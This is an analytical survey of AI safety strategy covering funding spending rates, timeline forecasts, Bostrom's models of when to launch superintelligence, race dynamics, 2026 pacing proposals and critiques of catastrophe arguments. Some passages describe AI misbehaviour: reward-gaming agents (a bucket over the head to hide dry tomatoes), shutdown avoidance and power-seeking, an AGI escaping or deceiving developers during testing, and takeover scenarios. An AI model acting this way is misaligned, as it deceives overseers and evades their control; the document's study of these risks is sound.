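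Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of the roughly $3 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed it would eventually devote to the problem. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by a relative 2% to 39% or so. The gain was smallest when safety was hard and AI was far off.

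Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a warning period, during which funders know that AI is about to arrive and can spend some of their remaining money. If funders spent 10% of it over six months, the chance of success was 36% higher than with no warning. Spending 20% over a year made it 56% higher. The prospect of a warning made faster spending beforehand look better, even though one might expect it to favour saving. This may be because they assumed that money buys little extra research in the last months, and that existing research makes the final work more productive.

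### How far to trust the spending model

Cook and Corlouer name several weaknesses in their model. They think the most serious is that it leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, an omission that matters most if AI is far off. The model also doesn't let spending delay AI or let AI systems speed up safety research, though users can approximate the speed-up by making research cheaper over time. It keeps the returns to spending the same from year to year, whereas in practice grantmakers may find few good projects now and many more once they have helped to start them. Cook chose most of the around 40 inputs himself and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

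Some of the model's inputs soon went out of date. More than half of the $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to effective altruist donors was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his company FTX collapsed a few weeks later. In their model, a funder with much less money should spend a smaller share of it each year.

Trammell, who had argued for patience, reviewed the model and thought it contained mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending during the warning period depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars. This mistake bears on the 36% and 56% figures, but Cook replied that it did not affect the main results, which did not include a warning period.

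Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. If several funders care about the same problem, each one's best plan depends on what the others do. If one foundation spends faster, others might save more, leaving total spending about the same. Trammell said this partly explained why he and Cook reached different conclusions. Cook answered that people who fund AI safety share a goal, so treating them as one funder works well enough.

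A month after publishing the model, Cook ran it again with a range of values for nearly every input. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These results rest on few samples, but they seem a better guide than the 35% in the table, which holds only if the assumptions of an early date and a hard problem are right. Even these lower rates suggest that funders in 2022 were spending too slowly.

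### Planning without a date

The best plan in these models depends heavily on when AI will arrive, and forecasters disagree about that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. But Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the same panel's median date for AGI was 2050, and contrasts this with an investor's annual report that predicts AGI in 2027. The investor did not define AGI, while the panel defined it as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

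Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

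In March 2026, Ord responded to this disagreement by recommending what he calls "broad timelines". His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to 100. By transformative AI he means a system that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a wide range. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave at least a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050.

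Ord thinks this uncertainty is unlikely to clear up before the events themselves, so waiting for an agreed date means responding in a hurry. The uncertainty also doesn't entitle a government to pick the date it finds most convenient. In an interview that July, he compared the situation to living near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect one in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on earthworks that would take years to finish.

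Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI, because they are least ready for it. He is less sure that people who already work on AI safety should put more into the next year or two, since they may already be betting on an early date rather than hedging against it. Founding an organisation, building a research field or rising through a government department can take five to ten years, and people who assume that advanced AI is imminent will not start such long-term work.

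Ord gives the example of writing a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Even a project that loses half its value this way is the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because AI might arrive too soon, but he later met many people who had started working on existential risk because of the book. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

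Ord's figures also update Cotton-Barratt's calculation. If "soon" now means the next five years, a one-in-five chance of arrival in that time makes early arrival 0.25 times as likely as later arrival, close to the 2015 figure of 0.22. The argument once made about the next 20 years therefore now applies to the next five. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can outweigh the chance that a project finishes too late.

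### Whether to concentrate on the next few years

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. He puts a 25% chance on AI fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance on it doing so within five. He also expects work aimed at that period to achieve more, because less will have changed and researchers can design methods for the systems that will exist then. He thinks early arrival is also riskier, so there is more risk to reduce. If AI comes later, he expects most of this work to remain useful, more so than long-term work would be if AI came early.

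A commenter doubted that focusing on early dates does little harm, because AI companies have used the belief that AI will advance soon to justify racing ahead. This is a fair concern about how people use forecasts, but it is not a reason to avoid testing today's models for dangerous behaviour.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. MacAskill and his co-author compare full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. They think a small group is more likely to seize power if AI progress comes suddenly in 2027, while authoritarian countries are more likely to control the technology by 2045. They estimate that a future without AI takeover would be worth about 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. A researcher who could cut the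 risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there.

That comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need to achieve about three times as much in the earlier scenario. MacAskill and his co-author say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day, so the percentages deserve little weight.

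Forethought's distinction between people and money is more useful. An experienced researcher can start preparing today for advanced AI that arrives early, but it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027 because new organisations take time to hire and train staff. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers focus on early arrival and funders on arrival closer to 2035. For work on improving the future if humanity survives, it favours focusing on still later arrival, because the world is more likely to avoid a takeover in that case.

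Long research projects may also be worth starting even if AI arrives before they finish. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could take over an unfinished research programme. Without a programme to continue, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. People would still need a way to check the AI's work, as with any plan to leave research to AI.

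### Acting before the effects are clear

Laws and institutions are also subject to the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that people cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre when they were rare, but few people knew then why it might want to. The reasons were obvious by the time whole suburbs depended on driving, but the change was then much harder.

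AI development may also be getting harder to control. Forethought notes that people concerned about safety have close ties to the leading companies today, and would probably have less influence if governments took over the projects or China moved ahead. Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI development would eventually cost 50 times as much as it did in 2015. But this trend may not continue. Ord thinks that by 2035 high unemployment could make the public far more willing to regulate AI, so policies that look hopeless now might then be possible.

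The Collingridge dilemma only partly supports acting early, because early rules are likely to cover the wrong things. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct once they learn more. For AI, this favours giving a public body the staff and legal access to inspect new models over writing detailed rules for one kind of model that may soon be obsolete.

A related argument is that preparing too early seems less harmful than preparing too late. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have trained experts and built ways to test AI earlier than they needed to. As Sarma and colleagues explain, those investments would be useful in either case.

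They also set out the case against giving the argument for early action too much weight. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can hold back defensive uses of AI. It may also discourage research, and nobody would then know what they had missed. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread across many people and take years to appear. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of spending.

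Suppose preparation costs $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if AI came early. It is worth paying for if the chance of early arrival is above 1%. If the harm is $100 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and a large enough catastrophe would justify the spending at any probability above zero. But this assumes that the $10 billion prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a thousandth, the threshold for a $100 trillion catastrophe rises to 10%. The harm could far exceed the cost of preparing, which is a good reason to do some preparation before the date of arrival is clear, but how much to spend depends on what each further measure would achieve.

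Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that help no matter when AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, independent testing and international forums. They say strict safety rules that make sense only if AI is close need more justification and regular review. For dangerous capabilities, they want governments to assume the earlier plausible dates and test models before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists.

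Governments can base help for displaced workers on observed job losses and wages, but they need to build the systems for delivering it years in advance. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that it is enough for a government to name a capability now and promise to act when AI reaches it. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy.

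## How soon superintelligence should be built

Delaying superintelligence gives safety researchers more time, but about 170,000 people die every day, and a trustworthy superintelligence might cure most diseases and stop ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years, and in many it is zero.

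This doesn't conflict with his 2003 argument that safety is worth millions of years of delay, because there he counted everyone who might ever live.

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. The patient might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but not so long that they die of the disease first.

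### Where the 97% threshold comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

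If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after it is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching now and never launching give the same average number of years of life. He does not offer it as an acceptable risk, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

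An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. One commenter points out that a launch could then pass the test even if it was certain to kill almost 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. Yet those survivors could have descendants, while the original gamble could leave no survivors, so people who care about future generations should think the original gamble is even worse.

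### How long people now alive should wait

A launch next year might be safer than one today. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The initial risk does not appear in the formula and affects only how long people must wait for the risk to fall far enough.

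People should wait longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately because waiting reduces the risk so little. They should wait 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year, because the risk soon becomes low.

Discounting later years usually favours a longer wait. Most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while death in a failed launch is immediate, so discounting shrinks the benefit far more than the loss. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

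People have more reason to launch superintelligence soon if it would make life better as well as longer. But they would have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so even if it were a thousand times better, they should still wait if the risk is high and falling quickly.

Risk aversion generally favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years if losing meant immediate death. Bostrom models this by valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. Using a figure from health economics, he treats twice as much life as about 1.7 times as good.

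The table gives the best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

| What people care about | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
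| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Launching is dangerous even after these waits. In the last row, the risk starts at 50% and is still about 21% at launch. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait two decades for a safer launch, but a 75-year-old with cancer cannot. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

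The opposite could follow if about 70 years makes a full life and further years add little, because the young would then be risking something the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view and suspects it appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

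### The same case with humanity's survival as the goal

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work. The following calculation is not his, but it uses his formula to show how much the choice of view matters. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year.

For people now alive, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1), or about 19%, which takes a little over nine years. Another year of research would then cut the risk by 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of a successful launch, so waiting would no longer be worth it.

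If only humanity's survival counts, deaths from old age don't matter, and the only reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year, slightly more than Ord's estimates imply for all causes except AI. The launch should then come after about 39 years, when the risk from AI reaches 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
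|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9 years | 19% | 900 years | 80% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 545 years | 95% |

The calculation for humanity's survival uses a condition from Binder's 2021 paper *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk, meaning the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. When the risk from AI is 1%, another year of research raises the 99% chance of a safe launch by about a thousandth, which only just offsets a background risk of 0.1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best time to launch is after 17 years, when the risk from AI is 9%.

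*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rough guess that each year of delay would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes would add only about 0.0001 points a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry. The better reason to hurry is the danger from new technologies such as synthetic biology, which an aligned superintelligence could help to reduce.

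Even if only people now alive count, the nine-year wait is probably too short. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are not yet old, so only about 1% of the current population will die each year over the next two decades. At that rate, Bostrom's formula gives a launch after about 18 years, at a risk of about 8%. The gap between the two views' launch dates is then about 21 years instead of 30.

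### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

Bostrom sums up his practical suggestion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests that developers reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

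In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. A risk that starts at 50% would be about 30% when AGI arrives, 21% four months later, and 15% after another year. The best time to launch is at the end of that year, 1.3 years after AGI first becomes possible.

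If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do better to bring it forward. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 20%, they should reach AGI immediately, if they can, and then pause for 1.3 years. The fastest period of safety research would then begin five years sooner.

The case for hurrying depends on this burst of safety progress, and the percentages are assumptions. The model also places all the danger from AGI at launch. In practice, an AGI could escape or deceive its developers during testing, or a government could steal it, so the pause might be one of the most dangerous periods. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI might raise death rates before launch, for example by helping people make bioweapons, which would shorten the best pause.

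A pause could be more useful if its length depended on what researchers found. Bostrom models this with a series of safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 20% risk would therefore pass four times out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a clear warning. In the five-year scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. Testing helps only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

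Anyone who expects a medical breakthrough soon has a good reason to want superintelligence later, because better medicine could prevent many of the deaths that would occur during a long wait. Suppose AGI is already available with a risk of 80%, and research progresses slowly after an initial burst. The best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates, but 18 years if people stop ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, but he does not estimate its probability.

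### How pauses can fail

Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless, leaving people less willing to accept another when it would help. Work might move to less careful developers or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly afterward, giving people less time to get used to weaker systems first.

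A pause could also become a permanent ban if officials kept postponing the launch, and the surveillance needed to enforce it could make governments more authoritarian.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead over competitors to do more safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, though a national security exemption might push development into the military. An international ban could also cover military work, but a ban strict enough to prevent cheating would leave nowhere to develop AI if it went on too long.

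He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle. He does not estimate how likely any of these failures are, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might do some good, for instance by persuading governments to fund safety research as a compromise.

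### What growth and longer lives are worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his model, society decides how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow quickly but might cause extinction in any year. The best length of time maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the welfare people get from consumption, according to notes on a lecture by Jones (Markus Academy, 2023).

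How soon superintelligence should be built depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, society should use the AI for 40 years. Survivors would then be 55 times as rich, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

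Longer lives can justify more risk, because another 40 healthy years may be worth a great deal even to someone who has little use for more money. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medical benefits than on wealth, and is weaker if less dangerous AI could provide most of those benefits.

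### The case for stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want governments to ban its development. Bostrom describes their proposal as a global treaty with no end date that would also restrict the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence could help make it safe.

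Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. If the initial risk is 99% and research cuts it by 1% a year, the best delay for people now alive is 35.5 years in Bostrom's simplest model and 97 years with a 3% discount rate. If research cannot reduce that risk at all, the best choice for them is never to launch superintelligence. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore support a very long ban without giving any weight to future generations.

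In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects more to the values in Bostrom's paper. He agrees that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend lives enormously, but he cares about future generations and thinks it was reckless to publish an analysis that leaves them out. Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström answers that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to study that view first, especially if policymakers take the results literally.

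Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He suspects that if you asked people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would reject even a 1% risk. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence.

The comparison with surgery seems to strengthen his point about consent, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. People who die during a delay may not have agreed to it either, but we usually think exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to save them from an old one.

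Most people also want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because older people want their grandchildren to be safe while younger people want their parents to live long enough to benefit. The wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out, and because living people hold it, even someone who counts only existing people has a reason to include it.

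Giving some weight to humanity's survival can considerably delay the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people value humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive, the best time to launch is after about 17 years instead of nine, when the risk is about 9%.

Bostrom's models also leave out outcomes worse than death. If a misaligned AI, or a dictator with an obedient one, might keep people alive in misery, the tolerable risk is lower. But he points out that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone.

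### Why a race can defeat a delay

Even if everyone wanted to wait, competition might lead them to launch early. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who could each deploy AGI first. The one that does gets almost all the benefit if the AGI works, but both suffer equally if it goes wrong.

Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of success. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, failure is a catastrophe worth −200 to each side, and launching subtracts 10 from the launcher's payoff. The side that launches can expect 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, while a side that lets its rival launch can expect −80. Both would be better off if nobody launched, which is worth zero. But a side that expects its rival to launch soon gains 50 by launching first.

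Making the catastrophe worse does not remove the incentive to go first. If each side lost 2,000 in it, the payoff would be −750 for going first and −800 otherwise, so going first would still be better by 50. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which rivals launch despite an expected loss, and shows that this range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

A side that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's launch had only a 50% chance of success, letting it go first would be worth −100 in the original example, and going first would be better by 70. This extra incentive does grow with how bad a catastrophe would be, so the people who fear AI most may feel the most pressure to build it.

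The result depends on each side expecting the other to launch. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before a race begins and can both hold back if a catastrophe would be bad enough. In the example here, a side that is sure its rival will wait expects zero from waiting and −30 from launching. Rivals who want a delay therefore need a way to check that both are keeping to it.

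Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe launches and sharing the gains from safe ones. In the example, going first would bring no advantage if the loser received about 42% of the prize. Both remedies could be hard to enforce. No court could collect damages after extinction, though Tan argues that the threat of liability could still deter developers. A country might also doubt that a rival with superintelligence would keep a promise to share.

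Governments may also accept more risk than is best for humanity. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it. If it cares only about its own survival and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, then under Binder's condition it would launch superintelligence once the risk fell to 33%, compared with 1% for humanity as a whole. Safety research that lowered the risk from 40% to 30% could make a catastrophe more likely, because the government would launch at 30% but would have waited at 40%.

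### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

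Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it to help build a better one. The aim is to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

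These waiting periods would delay superintelligence by a few months at most. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay. The effect is small because researchers can keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain an extra year or two.

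The benefit of a 126-day delay depends on when it happens. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the delay would lower a 50% risk to about 48%. At the faster rates Bostrom assumes for the months just after AGI arrives, the delay would lower the same risk to about 34%.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei's proposals are far too weak. He compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, even though the driver needs to stop.

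Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without really arguing for it.

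OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead of a waiting period. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Unlike a waiting period with a fixed end date, such a limit could stay in place until somebody has made the model safer.

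The limits would need a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could easily game it. Limiting perplexity might also push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

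## The view that present harms and other causes come first

People who doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival see less reason to slow it down. Some think the argument for catastrophe is too weak to base priorities on, or that AI will change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. Others accept that there may be some danger but would rather deal with the harm AI does today, or spend money on causes such as fighting malaria, where they can be surer of doing good.

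Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, counted how often people give reasons of this kind. They used three language models to pick out the reasoning of guests in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The table shows how many guests gave some of the main reasons for optimism.

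| Reason for optimism | Guests |
|---|---|
| There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | 10 |
| The danger is people misusing AI, not AI acting by itself | 8 |
| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate | 5 |
| Other catastrophic threats are more serious | 5 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | 4 |
| The real danger is that AI makes existing social and economic harms worse | 4 |

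Guests on one podcast disagreed more often about what AI will be like than about what deserves priority. When Koçak and colleagues paired the guests' optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, they traced 40% of the underlying disagreements to claims about cause and effect and 26% to forecasts, but only 11% to value judgements. Better evidence might therefore settle much of the dispute. But the guests are not a representative sample, and people who work on other causes, such as malaria, have little reason to appear on the podcast.

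### Whether the argument for catastrophe is strong enough

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges a central part of the argument for AI catastrophe, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI trying to cure cancer could use more money and computing power, and it could not cure anything if somebody switched it off.

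In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. But he argues that the case for a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many kinds of intelligent agent would seek power, or something like it, to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

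One defence of the strong claim is that training can give AI the wrong goals. Researchers have found many small examples. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys as well as open chests with them, and it ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that many of these cases involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of error that would lead an AI to disempower humanity. Misalignment can also be minor, as in an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

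Thorstad thinks language models understand people too well to make the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model's answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This is weak evidence, because it shows that the model can identify what people consider right, but an AI could do that without acting on it. Thorstad also notes that an AI aiming to disempower people would gain nothing by telling them.

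The other defence is a 2021 mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, roughly speaking, an action that keeps more options open is the best one under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for its final state. It can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between three others. If you assign four different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutdown gets the largest reward in only a quarter of cases, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest.

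Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, the same method of counting implies that the agent will enter it in three-quarters of cases. If the count predicts what agents do, developers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

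The count also doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. Someone who likes helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her would be a robber if you swapped those two values, but that doesn't mean they came close to becoming one.

This is a good objection to treating the theorem as proof that AI will be dangerous, but it weakens the wider case less. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, while in the version of the argument that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the claim is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. If companies build thousands of systems, a few failures might be enough, although the systems that failed would still have to overcome people and other AIs. Misuse and the gradual loss of human influence do not require an AI that seeks power.

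Thorstad says that doubts about AI risk may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. How much more attractive depends on how likely an AI catastrophe still seems after accounting for those doubts. Someone whose estimate drops from 10% to 1% has a tenth as much reason to fund AI safety. But a 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people is still 80 million expected deaths.

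The computer scientist Cal Newport objects more bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He says that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the reply that AI will work out the missing steps by itself as 1960s futurism. If he is right, the danger over the next few years is smaller than many people at these companies believe. But forecasters have mostly underestimated AI so far, and people can increasingly measure how much AI can contribute to AI research.

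### Whether ordinary institutions can adapt

Other critics expect AI to become far more capable but think its effects will come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not as something like a separate species. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

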